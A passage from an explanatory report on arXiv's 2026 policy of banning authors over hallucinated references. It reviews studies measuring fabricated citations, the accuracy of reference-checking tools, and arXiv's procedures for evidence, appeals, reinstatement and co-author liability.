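This is stronger evidence about newcomers than Elazar and Antoniak's study, which found only a small difference between junior and established authors in how many abstracts looked LLM-written. The two results are compatible, since established researchers may use LLMs almost as much but catch more of the mistakes. The first finding concerns averages, though, and many well-published researchers also cited works that don't exist.

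By 2025 the less published group had almost doubled its arXiv output relative to the comparison group, nearly closing the gap. This fits the earlier finding by Kusumegi and colleagues that researchers post more papers once they adopt LLMs, and it means the people most prone to the error now submit far more papers than before. Prolific authors were more likely to be in the comparison group, which could have exaggerated the earlier gap, but the result held when Yin and colleagues compared only people with the same output in the year of the paper.

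The hallucinated references are spread thinly across many papers. Yin and colleagues found little sign that they came mainly from junk papers with wholly invented bibliographies, so arXiv probably could not remove most of them by catching a small number of bad actors. Over the period studied, the proportion of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the proportion in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. On SSRN, the proportion of heavily affected papers rose by 2 points, but the proportion of lightly affected ones rose more. The typical offender on arXiv therefore submits a paper with one or two hallucinated references among mostly genuine ones, and may have done real research and been careless only with the bibliography.

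### What gets past moderators and reviewers

The study also drew on something that outsiders do not normally see, a set of 30,981 submissions that arXiv rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. By the end of that period, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, which Yin and colleagues give as 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. (The 0.39% above would make it 5.6 times, so they must have calculated the ratio on a different base.)

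Rejected manuscripts probably have a higher rate of fake references because authors who don't check their references tend to be careless in other ways that moderators notice. Moderators were not looking for fake references, but some of the difference may come from arXiv's automated screening, which flags problems such as odd bibliographies and sends those papers to a moderator.

Rejected papers have a higher rate of hallucinated references, but arXiv accepts many more papers than it rejects, so most hallucinated references are in accepted papers. Yin and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of hallucinated references pass moderation. That estimate predates all the limits of the past year, and the stricter rules for surveys and new authors may have lowered the share since.

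Peer review does not catch many hallucinated references either. Yin and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The figure comes from biology, and journals in arXiv's fields may catch more or fewer. Still, it casts some doubt on the peer-review condition that follows a ban, because it suggests that reviewers rarely look up references, though they may well judge whether the research is sound.

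### The Lancet audit

A week before Dietterich's announcement, Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reported on another large count. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 models, had published it with colleagues in The Lancet. They examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, with 125.6 million references, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

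CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* explains how the researchers identified fabricated references. After filtering out likely false alarms, they looked for each suspect reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed it as fabricated if none of the four had it. If a database had the work but the reference gave the wrong identifier, they recorded an ordinary error. About 91% of the references the system classed as fabricated really were.

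These results can't be compared directly with those of Yin and colleagues, although the percentages are close. One in 277, or 0.36%, is a share of papers, while arXiv's 0.39% is a share of references, and a paper has dozens of references.

The two estimates still disagree when converted to the same unit. Both studies used open-access papers from PubMed Central, but Yin and colleagues estimated 8,140 hallucinated references there in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. A difference that large has to come from what each study counted. Yin and colleagues estimated a statistical excess, which covers any academic reference whose title they could not find and does not require identifying individual fakes. Topaz and colleagues had to be confident about each reference, so they filtered heavily. They later described the suspected fabrications as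 invented titles and author names attached to identifiers that lead to unrelated papers. A search built around such mismatches would miss a fake with no identifier.

The Lancet figures are therefore better read as a minimum, made up mostly of cases that a closer check would confirm. Yin and colleagues' figure is closer to an estimate of the total, but it is uncertain because it is inferred. Neither can be converted into the other. Both studies found that the rise was sharpest in mid-2024 and that most affected papers have few fabricated references. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the papers his group identified had only one or two, and that many of these were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not checked an AI tool's output. But in one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

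### The trend through late 2026

Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) of 28 November carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The best support for this comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings*, published earlier that month, in which Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings about LLMs on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In one of the original studies, from 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated any, though some other models still did. Queen and Zou class the finding as expired, which means that no more than a fifth of the original effect remains by their fitted trend. Turner (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the headline, puts the fabrication rate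 of the best current models "at or approaching zero".

In the September test by Topaz and colleagues, however, the five models released in 2026 still fabricated 35.3% of references, though this was well below the average for all 26 models.

The different tasks may explain much of this disagreement. A model writing a short literature review can cite any relevant works, and will tend to cite ones it can recall well. Topaz and colleagues asked for the one missing reference in a specialised passage, with its authors and identifier, and did not let the models search. The newest model they tested came out in May 2026, so it was older than the best ones in Queen and Zou's test. Queen and Zou also found that hallucination in niche subjects had declined but not disappeared. An author who asks an LLM for the standard papers on a topic probably runs little risk now, but one who asks it to find support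 for a narrow claim faces conditions closer to those in Topaz's test.

Much of the other evidence is out of date by the time it appears, so a rate of hallucinated references from a paper published in 2026 may describe models that many researchers have stopped using. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared LLMs and found that the models' median age was 15.6 months when the results came out.

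Not everyone uses the latest models, though. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes research that found hallucination rates on legal questions were probably not improving in free and low-cost models. *Commit or Abstain?* reports no consistent decline in fake legal citations over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Law is a hard case because many court decisions are behind paywalls, and scientific papers are easier to look up. Still, a student on a free plan may be much more likely to get a fake reference than the headline results for the best models suggest.

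Counts of hallucinated references in published papers had not started falling by early 2026. Besides the Lancet audit's one in 277, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 17 hallucinated references in the 2026 proceedings of SIGCSE, a computing education conference, up from 3 the year before. The numbers are small, but people confirmed each reference by hand. Such counts also reflect older models, since a paper that appears in February 2026 may contain references generated the previous summer.

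If better models fabricate references less often, the number of fake references won't necessarily fall in proportion, because it also depends on how many references people generate with LLMs and how many they check. Yin and colleagues suggest that the steep rise from mid-2024 may reflect new AI search and research assistants, which made it easy to generate whole bibliographies. With arXiv's submissions nearly doubling in two years, the fabrication rate would have to nearly halve to keep the number of fakes constant, even if authors relied on LLMs no more than before. People may also check less once LLMs are nearly always right.

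The arXiv figures in Yin and colleagues' study end in August 2025, nine months before Dietterich announced the ban, so they cannot show whether hallucinated references on arXiv were still increasing by then. Repeating the count on papers from the second half of 2026 would show whether better models have begun to reduce hallucinated references, though it would be hard to separate that effect from the ban's.

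## What counts as proof and how references are checked

Dietterich's standard requires that an LLM generated something in the paper and that there is "incontrovertible evidence" the authors did not check it. Neither his thread nor arXiv's written policies define "incontrovertible". Sigurðsson gave CERN Courier a different version, "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", which emphasizes the text's origin and doesn't mention checking. The two versions usually lead to the same result, but they differ for an author who copies a nonexistent reference from someone else's paper, because he plainly didn't check it but may never have used an LLM.

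### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence in the paper | Shows that an LLM wrote it? | Shows that nobody checked it? | Among Dietterich's examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-comment | Almost always | Yes | Yes |
| Placeholder data | Yes, if the model's instruction is still attached | Yes | Yes, with the instruction |
| Work that does not exist | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Real title with wrong authors | Sometimes | Depends on how wrong they are | Unclear |
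| Real work cited for something it does not say | No | Rarely | No |

Many of the best-documented hallucinated citations come from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, ran its reference checker on 4,841 accepted papers, and its staff confirmed 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted the 100 by their most obvious fault. It classed 66 as wholly invented and 27 as mixtures of true and false details. In four, the main fault was an identifier that led to an unrelated paper. Two contained unfilled placeholders, and one credited a plausible title to a researcher who had written similar pieces.

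A leftover chatbot comment is the strongest evidence because it meets both parts of the standard, showing that AI generated the text and that the authors didn't check it. The only innocent explanation is that the paper quotes a chatbot on purpose, which a moderator can tell from the surrounding text.

Placeholder data is equally strong proof if the model's instruction to replace it is still there, as in Dietterich's example. Without the instruction, the author may have left a row of dummy numbers in from an early draft. That still shows that nobody read the final version carefully, but not that an LLM wrote it. Placeholders in references leave the same doubt about their source. One NeurIPS paper cited "Firstname Lastname and Others", with an identifier "to be updated". Ansari attributes this to a model that didn't finish its task. That is likely, but people also leave template text in their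 papers.

Nobody can have read a work that does not exist, so a reference to one shows that the author didn't check it. Another NeurIPS paper cites a nonexistent article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", giving a real engineering journal, a volume, page numbers and a DOI. It is usually reasonable to infer that an LLM invented such a reference, but the reference alone doesn't prove it. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found that Google Scholar lists a 2024 conference paper on attacking chatbots that was never published, and that more than one paper cites it. Ansari found one of the 100 NeurIPS citations in an early version of an arXiv preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari thinks a model learned the false entry from the preprint, but the NeurIPS authors could have copied it themselves.

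Because of cases like these, Sakai and colleagues argue that a nonexistent reference alone should not bring an immediate penalty. Their objection is weaker when a paper has several such references that appear nowhere else, since they are then unlikely to have been copied.

### Real titles with wrong authors

A wrong author list can be anything from an obvious fake to a clerical slip. In one obvious fake that GPTZero found, a citation credited a real paper about a web-browsing agent to "John Doe and Jane Smith" and gave an arXiv identifier that belongs to a different article. But according to Sakai and colleagues, Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar both omit the first author of a 2019 OpenAI report, so anyone who imports either record gets the authors wrong without using an LLM.

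A harder example from Ansari's collection is a citation of MuSR, a test of reasoning in language models. The citation has the right title and three correct authors, but it leaves out two others, adds someone who did not work on the paper and names the wrong conference. An LLM probably produced it, though a person working from memory could have made the same mistakes, so this citation alone is not "incontrovertible" evidence.

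Dietterich did not say how arXiv would treat such cases. He mentioned "incorrect references" only in his post about authors' responsibilities, while his examples of proof mention only "hallucinated references". Researchers don't agree on what that term covers. Yin and colleagues counted only titles that don't exist. Sakai and colleagues also counted a reference that resembles a real paper if at least two key details, such as the authors and the page numbers, match no reliable source. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, count a reference as hallucinated if any single field is wrong, even the year. That definition may suit a tool that helps authors correct their bibliographies, but a ban based on it would catch a large share of honest researchers.

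The definition matters because references often mix real and false details. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 hallucinated references in computing education papers from 2025 and 2026. Thirteen were entirely invented. The other 17 had a real title but at least some fabricated authors, and seven of those listed at least one correct author. Ansari found a much smaller share of mixtures, probably because the two groups searched differently. GPTZero's tool flags citations it cannot verify, whereas Denny and colleagues checked the author lists of references with real titles.

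Citing a real work for something it does not say is the weakest evidence of unchecked AI output, because people also misread papers without AI. Denny and colleagues mention a 2021 study, published before ChatGPT existed, which found that authors in their field did not always describe the conclusions of cited papers accurately. Tay notes that a few new tools compare a claim with the full text of its source, but no method is foolproof. Dietterich made authors responsible for "misleading content" but did not list it as proof.

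### How a tool checks a reference

A checking tool extracts the reference list from a paper, splits each entry into its parts, searches for the work, and compares what it finds with the entry. Each step can make a real reference look false or let a false one through.

Extracting references is hard because most tools start from a PDF, which records where letters sit on the page but often little about how the text is structured. Reference lists also run across columns and pages. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID, a common extraction program, sometimes returned only about 10 of a paper's 50 references because it lost the list at a page break. Because a tool can't flag a fake reference it never extracted, Li and colleagues have an LLM compare the extracted text with an image of the page. They also warn that reference parsers occasionally hallucinate details, so a tool can flag an error that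 it introduced, not the author.

Parsing means deciding which words in a reference are the authors, the title, the journal and so on. Every journal has its own style, and authors mix styles within one list. If the program mistakes the last author's name for the start of the title, it searches for a title that doesn't exist. A missing space can also join a DOI to the next word, so the DOI doesn't resolve.

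A search can miss a genuine work if the tool checks too few databases. HalluCiteChecker, for example, consults only local copies of arXiv and two computing bibliographies, so it is unlikely to find a history monograph. Larger databases each lack different works. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, gave the model GPT-5.1 access to Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. It tended to call a reference fake if any one of the three had no match, and it wrongly flagged 47.8% of genuine references. They recommend flagging a reference only if the work is missing from all the databases or its details conflict with a record. Databases that list fake papers can cause the opposite error. A tool that relies on Google Scholar, for example, may confirm the nonexistent paper on attacking chatbots.

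Reference checkers usually compare titles using a similarity score. Sakai and colleagues use 1 − *d* / *L*, where *d* is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other and *L* is the length of the longer title. They flag any score below 0.9. One paper they examined cites "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", which is how Semantic Scholar lists a real paper titled "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural language generation tasks". The short title has 60 characters and the full one 86, so *d* is 26 and the score is about 0.70. The tool flags this real paper because a database cut off its title. A lower threshold would accept the citation, but it would also accept fakes that change a few words of a real title.

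Comparing authors introduces further errors, partly because the records that tools treat as correct can be wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's database. In 229, the reference was correct in the PDF but garbled in the publisher's data, for instance by splitting the surname Chesñevar in two. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search services through a checker, which marked seven as particularly suspicious. All seven works were real, but some had no DOI, some had changed title between versions, and one had lost a word from its title.

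### Five tools on 104 references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Fidan Badalova and Philipp Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had first checked the references by hand and found 71 genuine and 33 problematic.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
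| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but it flagged half of the genuine ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problematic references. HalRef did worse than guessing, because it flagged a larger share of genuine references (75%) than of problematic ones (73%). Its designer built it for the page layout of one family of conferences, which may explain the result.

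The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from a single document. Even if the 71 genuine references were a random sample, RefChecker's actual false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 62%. "Problematic" also covered wrong venues and broken DOIs as well as invented works. These error rates may therefore not apply to arXiv papers, which differ in layout, subject and the kinds of mistake they contain.

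### Why most flags are false

False positives matter so much because hallucinated references are rare. An estimated 0.39% of arXiv references were hallucinated in August 2025. At that rate, 10,000 references would include 39 hallucinated and 9,961 genuine ones. If RefChecker performed as it did in Badalova and Mayr's test, it would catch about 38 of the hallucinated references (39 × 32/33) and wrongly flag about 5,050 of the genuine ones (9,961 × 36/71). A moderator would therefore see about 133 false alarms for each hallucinated reference caught.

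In general, if *p* is the share of references that are hallucinated, *c* the share of those that the tool catches and *f* the share of genuine references it flags, the proportion of flags that are correct is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For RefChecker this comes to 0.74%. For HalluCiteChecker it is almost the same, 0.75%, because the tool has both a lower false-positive rate and a lower catch rate. When *p* is this small, the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of *c* to *f*. The calculation somewhat exaggerates the problem, because 0.39% counts only nonexistent titles and some other flags would point to real errors in the bibliography, though those errors wouldn't justify a ban.

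Better tools exist. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,526 references with 14 kinds of error. The independent tools and models they ran without database access had false-positive rates from 4.3% to 70.2%. Their best result came from a two-stage system: their own rule-based checker handles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to an LLM. This system caught 99% of the fakes and flagged 3.7% of genuine references. They treat these results as an upper limit on performance because they developed the checker alongside the benchmark. At those rates, checking 10,000 arXiv references would still produce about 369 false alarms and 39 correct flags.

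With about 30 references per paper and a false-positive rate of 3.7%, about two-thirds of papers with no fake references would still have at least one flagged, assuming false alarms fell at random. The false-positive rate would have to drop below 0.4%, roughly a tenth of what the two-stage system achieved, for half of all flags to be correct.

Preprints are harder to check because they cite so much recent work. When Kim and colleagues tested models on papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 without database access flagged 75.9% of genuine references, up from 41.1% on older papers. It apparently treated unfamiliar papers as fake. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which have more recent training data, flagged only 7.3% and 12.0%. Newer models may do better still. Databases also take time to add new papers.

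High accuracy figures for checking tools often come from collections in which fakes are common. Li and colleagues report that their system caught 97.1% of 957 references that two conferences had already rejected as fabricated. Because all 957 were fakes, this result does not measure false alarms. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined references that models had generated on request, where fakes are also common. A second model with web access rechecked 75 references that the software had classed as hallucinated and found that only eight were real. If a similar tool were applied to arXiv, a much larger share of its flags would be wrong because most references there are genuine.

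Checkers can reduce the work by starting with papers that have several flagged references. Sakai and colleagues had 2,950 papers with at least one flag and checked each by hand until they found a fake or ran out of flagged references. They confirmed a fake in only 5% of papers with one flag, but in 41% of those with three and 61% of those with four. All ten papers with nine or more flags contained one. But about two-thirds of the 295 papers with confirmed fakes had only one or two flags, so stopping after the most heavily flagged papers would miss most of the papers with fakes. This matters on arXiv, where the typical case is a paper with one or two fakes.

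### The survey audit that fell from 17% to 0.14%

In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) withdrew their own finding from January 2026. The January version examined 50 arXiv survey papers about LLMs and reported that 17% of their citations could not be traced to any digital object. İlter took this as evidence of widespread hallucination, but reexamined the data after a reader asked how the figures fitted together.

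The original program extracted 5,514 citations from PDFs and labelled 939 of them phantoms. For the new audit, İlter took the bibliographies from the source files that authors upload to arXiv and recovered 9,281 references. Of the 939 phantoms, 208 matched no reference in these bibliographies and were probably scraps of tables, captions and broken lines. The new checks automatically confirmed 652 of the others as real works. Many had looked false because the PDF had lost the space after a DOI, so the program read the next word as part of the DOI. None of the 939 turned out to be a fabricated reference.

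The corrected audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that İlter could check, a rate of 0.14%. The first program had missed these and flagged real works as fabricated. It had extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and nine of the 13 were in those papers.

The new figure has weaknesses too. Eleven of the 13 fakes were in two papers, so another sample of 50 could give quite a different rate. No second person reviewed the verdicts, which İlter prepared with help from Claude. But only an enormous error would bring the rate near 17%.

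The fakes that remained were hard to detect. Nine of them combined parts of real publications, which İlter calls "chimeric" references. One cites CodeMixBench, a real preprint, with its correct arXiv identifier but two extra authors, an altered title and the wrong conference. A tool that checks only the identifier would miss these errors. The first automated check put only five of the 13 fakes in its most suspicious categories, because the other eight had titles that resembled real ones. An automated comparison of author lists caught only two of the nine chimeric references, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

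### What a person has to verify

When a tool flags a reference, someone still has to check it and rule out ordinary explanations. The first step is to look at the entry in the submitted PDF or source file, since the tool may have misread it. arXiv is well placed to do this because it holds the source files of many papers.

An identifier alone is weak evidence of whether a reference is real. İlter found 41 references to real works with faulty identifiers, and in 30 of these the identifier led to a different paper. Two others had numbers that a publisher displays as DOIs but never registered. Wrong or dead links are therefore common in honest bibliographies, while the CodeMixBench reference had a working link.

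A more decisive test is to look where the cited work should be. A journal's contents page can show that a different article occupies the cited pages. Denny and colleagues used this kind of evidence to challenge a reference to page 974 of a conference's 2023 proceedings, where no paper begins. Theses, technical reports and workshop papers often have no complete list. If a reference could plausibly be to one of these, it may be impossible to prove that the work doesn't exist, so the reference shouldn't count as incontrovertible evidence.

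The checker also has to look for a real work that the author might have meant and, if there is one, decide whether a typing error, a changed title or a bad database record could explain the differences. A missing co-author is much easier to explain innocently than an author list made up entirely of people who did not write the paper. Denny and colleagues began with 464 suspect references, searched for each by hand and had a second reviewer check those they could not find, after which only 30 remained suspect.

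Dietterich's standard also requires evidence that an LLM was involved. Searching for the false reference will show whether it already appears, with the same wrong details, in Google Scholar or an earlier paper. If it does, the author may have copied it, and a ban needs further evidence, such as a leftover meta-comment or other invented references that appear nowhere else.

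## How a case is decided and what follows a ban

Before arXiv bans an author, a moderator must flag the problem and the section chair, the senior volunteer responsible for that subject area, must then confirm the evidence. Dietterich described this process to 404 Media, as Ha (2026) reports in TechCrunch. The author can appeal. arXiv has published little about how these steps work in practice, and its older written rules mainly cover other kinds of cases.

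Suppose a doctoral student in machine learning submits a paper in late May 2026. She wrote nearly all of it herself, but two of its 30 references came from a chatbot and don't exist.

### How the paper comes to arXiv's attention

arXiv's detection algorithm picks out some papers for scrutiny, and moderators notice others. According to CERN Courier, the number of submissions that arXiv holds back for review has climbed even faster than its rejection rate, and it often ends up rejecting them. The student's paper may well not be among them, because an algorithm that looks for LLM-like prose has little to find in a paper that a person mostly wrote. Dietterich also conceded, in a reply to a critic, that both the algorithm and the moderators could be biased, and he invited researchers to study the problem.

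The moderators are unlikely to look up her references. The Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a report in *Nature*, says nearly 300 moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day, with almost 4,000 more waiting to go online in October. At a minute per reference and 30 references per paper, looking up every reference by hand would take them 500 hours a day. Dietterich said in the same report that arXiv was testing LLM-based moderation tools but was still far from using them. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that plenty of tools exist and the hard part is testing them and building them into arXiv's system. The tools also go out of date quickly, as AI models change and authors adapt to arXiv's measures.

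If nobody notices the references, the paper goes online, and a reader can then file a Code of Conduct complaint. An ordinary message may not be enough. The researcher Tuğrulcan Elmas replied to Dietterich's thread that he had complained months earlier about an AI paper with hallucinated references, and he was sarcastic about the answer he got. Dietterich asked whether he had filed a Code of Conduct complaint, which has a separate form. arXiv keeps these complaints confidential, so the student would probably not learn who had reported her.

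arXiv has announced no deadline for such complaints. Nor has it announced whether the one-year ban applies to papers posted before 14 May 2026. This could matter to a lot of people, since hallucinated references had been building up on arXiv for about three years by then.

### What the section chair confirms

According to TechSpot, the moderator flags and verifies the evidence, which would make the section chair's review a second check. It is unclear how thorough that review is. In ordinary moderation, section chairs check whether moderators followed the procedure and seldom overrule them on a paper's content. If they treated bans the same way, their confirmation would add little. However, whether a cited article exists is a question of fact, and the chair can repeat the moderator's searches in a few minutes. This is a quick precaution against banning someone by mistake, since checking tools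 often flag genuine references.

A reader's complaint may be handled differently. Under arXiv's rules for enforcing the Code of Conduct, a committee of staff, leaders or advisers decides whether someone has broken the Code, but Dietterich mentioned only the section chair. The section chair could therefore decide the student's case if a moderator flagged her references, and a committee could decide it if a reader did, though the committee might ask the section chair to look at the evidence. arXiv has not explained how the two procedures relate.

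Under the same rules, anyone who breaks the Code is entitled to a written warning that explains the violation, any further penalty and how long that penalty will last. So the student should at least find out what she did wrong and when her ban ends. But nothing requires arXiv to ask for her side before it decides. Her side would hardly matter for two invented references that appear nowhere else, but it would if she had copied a false entry from somebody else's bibliography, because she might be the only person who knew where it came from.

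### Appeals

Dietterich told Nature that moderators would consider authors' appeals. TechSpot reports that authors can appeal before a ban becomes final, but neither Ha nor The Next Web mentions that timing. If TechSpot is right, the student might be able to keep submitting papers until arXiv decides her appeal. Otherwise, she would be banned while she waits for the decision.

arXiv's written enforcement rules are less generous. They warn that an appeal will not always be available, depending on the violation and on how much time the staff have. Dietterich's assurance is newer and concerns this kind of case, so it is probably the better guide, but the student couldn't point to a written right to appeal.

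arXiv describes only one appeals procedure in detail, in *Appealing a moderation decision*. It is for authors whose papers arXiv has declined or put in a different category. Moderators reconsider the paper, which may take some time. Their decision is final and comes without feedback, and arXiv won't consider repeated requests without new information.

If arXiv handles bans in a similar way, the student has one real chance to contest hers and should make the strongest case she can. The best evidence would be a copy of the supposedly nonexistent work, or the earlier paper she took the false entry from. Arguing that her experiments were sound would probably not help, because arXiv bans authors for failing to check LLM output, whatever the quality of the research.

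arXiv has not said what standard applies on appeal. It might have to show again that the evidence is incontrovertible, or the author might have to show that the decision was wrong. The difference could decide a case in which a citation has a real title and some wrong authors, where each side has a plausible explanation. It is also unclear whether the section chair who confirmed a ban can take part in hearing the appeal.

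### What happens to the paper

If a moderator catches the references before the paper goes online, arXiv can decline it. Dietterich's rule covers any submission, so arXiv could still ban the student for a year over a paper it never posted.

Once a paper is online, arXiv treats it as part of the permanent scholarly record. It considers an author's request for removal only if the submitter had no legal right to agree to the licence. arXiv itself can withdraw a paper that breaks its policies, add a note about the problem to the paper's public listing, or require a corrected version.

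Dietterich did not say which of these arXiv would use after a ban. If the rest of the student's paper is sound, a version without the two references would be best for readers. But arXiv has not made clear whether a banned author can still revise papers already online, so she might be unable to provide one.

### When the restrictions end

Dietterich did not say in his thread whether the requirement that a banned author's later papers first pass peer review would ever end, and reports differed. Ars Technica (2026) called the requirement permanent. Joy Buchanan, writing on Economist Writing Every Day, pointed out that this would amount to a lifetime ban on using arXiv for preprints, since an author could post only papers that had already passed review. She recalls that some researchers who had welcomed the one-year ban became nervous when she mentioned this. TechSpot reported that authors would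 have to publish in a peer-reviewed venue before they could return, which could mean one publication is enough.

Dietterich's words most directly imply a permanent restriction, but Sigurðsson described a milder practice to CERN Courier in July. He said an author can request reinstatement after the suspension. arXiv will then ask for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on why it suspended the author. He added that "typically, after three such submissions, there is no further restraint."

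On this account, some authors would regain full access after a year, although Dietterich had said the peer-review requirement would apply to everyone. Sigurðsson did not explain which reasons for a suspension lead to the requirement. It may apply to someone who submitted a table of invented data but not to someone who left a chatbot's offer of help in an abstract, though this is a guess. The student would also have to ask arXiv to restore her access, and Sigurðsson did not say how long arXiv takes to answer or whether it can refuse.

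Sigurðsson's version is probably the better guide to what will happen, because he spoke later, gave more detail and is responsible for every field on arXiv. However, nobody banned after the announcement can complete the year before May 2027, so when he says "typically" he must be describing either earlier suspensions or a plan. Earlier suspensions are possible, since Dietterich told Nature that arXiv already penalised breaches of its Code of Conduct before it standardised the sanctions for misuse of AI.

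arXiv may still examine an author's papers more closely after the formal restrictions end. It tells authors whose papers it has delayed or declined to expect closer scrutiny of later ones.

### A student banned in June 2026

How quickly the student writes papers and gets them accepted mostly determines how long she goes without free access, meaning the right to post a paper before anyone has reviewed it. Suppose arXiv bans her on 1 June 2026 and later asks for three peer-reviewed papers. She finishes a paper every eight months, starting in September 2026. This example assumes that a conference takes four months to accept a paper and a journal takes nine, including one round of revisions, but real review times vary widely.

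Assume also that each paper succeeds at the first attempt, that arXiv reinstates her as soon as the year is over, and that papers accepted during the ban count. Her papers would then reach arXiv as follows:

| Paper | Finished | On arXiv, conference route | On arXiv, journal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2026 | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| Second | May 2027 | September 2027 | February 2028 |
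| Third | January 2028 | May 2028 | October 2028 |

She would regain free access after 23 months if she used conferences and after 28 months if she used journals. If she had begun a four-year doctorate in September 2024, she would finish it a month before regaining free access through journals. Her first paper would appear nine months late on either route. A conference would accept it in January 2027, but she would have to wait for the ban to end.

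If she finishes her third paper *t* months after the ban begins and review takes *r* months, the restrictions last *t* + *r* months or 12 months, whichever is longer. Here *t* is 19, so even instant acceptance would leave her restricted for 19 months. A rejection adds another round of review. If the first conference rejected her third paper and she sent it straight to another, the total would rise from 23 months to 27. If she submitted to journals instead and the first rejected it, the total would rise from 28 months to 37.

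A more productive author could regain free access much sooner. Someone with three accepted papers ready on 1 June 2027 could submit two that day and, because of the monthly cap, the third on 1 July, for a total of 13 months. If arXiv did not impose the peer-review requirement, free access would return after 12 months. If it enforced the thread literally, free access would never return, and every later paper by the student would reach arXiv at least four or nine months after she finished it.

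### What counts as a reputable venue

These dates also depend on whether arXiv regards the student's chosen journal or conference as "reputable", a word Dietterich and Sigurðsson both used without defining it. Conferences can qualify, although The Next Web reported that later papers would need acceptance by a journal. Sigurðsson mentioned both journals and conferences, and so does arXiv's rule for computer science surveys, announced in *Attention Authors* (2025). This matters in machine learning, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. The student needs only an acceptance, so she doesn't have to wait for the paper to appear.

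arXiv has good reason to ask for more than an acceptance. Dietterich told Nature that some of the AI-generated material comes from paper mills, businesses that sell places in the author list of papers that journals have already accepted. Conferences have the same problem. Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity at the Free University of Berlin, told Times Higher Education that many papers submitted to scientific conferences had earlier been on sale from paper mills. If any acceptance were enough, a banned author could buy three.

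New journals, small regional conferences and workshops with light reviewing fall somewhere between a leading conference, which is plainly reputable, and a journal that prints anything for a fee, which isn't. A student might choose one of these because it decides quickly, then discover when she submits the paper to arXiv that the venue doesn't count as reputable.

*Appealing a moderation decision* says arXiv may decline work that a journal has accepted or published, so even acceptance by a well-known journal doesn't guarantee her a place there. Sigurðsson's account leaves open whether a paper declined this way would count toward her three.

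## Whether every listed author should be banned

Doctoral students rarely publish alone. If a supervisor had co-authored the student's paper, both would normally face the ban, because CERN Courier reports that arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible for a paper's content. Having written only one section would not be an excuse. Dietterich's posts never said outright that arXiv would ban every listed author, but most readers drew that conclusion.

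### The case for joint responsibility

arXiv receives a file and a list of names, which don't show who pasted in the references. Finding out can be expensive. Hussinger and Pellens (2019), in *Scientific misconduct and accountability in teams*, cite an estimate of more than $500,000 for a single misconduct investigation. A dispute over a bibliography would cost far less, but arXiv's moderators are volunteers, and co-authors who face a ban have every reason to blame each other. If all of them are liable, arXiv doesn't have to settle the dispute, and a professor can't escape by pointing to the postdoc who assembled the reference list.

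Joint responsibility also gives every co-author a reason to check. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach writes that his rule has always been to verify every claim, number and proof in a paper that carries his name. He runs the code a student wrote and reads the papers cited in an introduction a co-author wrote. Anyone who works this way will notice a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. Gehlbach argues that researchers who find arXiv's policy unreasonable should ask themselves what they have been putting their names on.

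Many scientists work to a looser standard. *Rules for collaborative scientific writing* (2016) asks whether a co-author understands the complete work well enough to explain and defend it to colleagues. A chemist could pass that test without looking up any of the references in the physics part.

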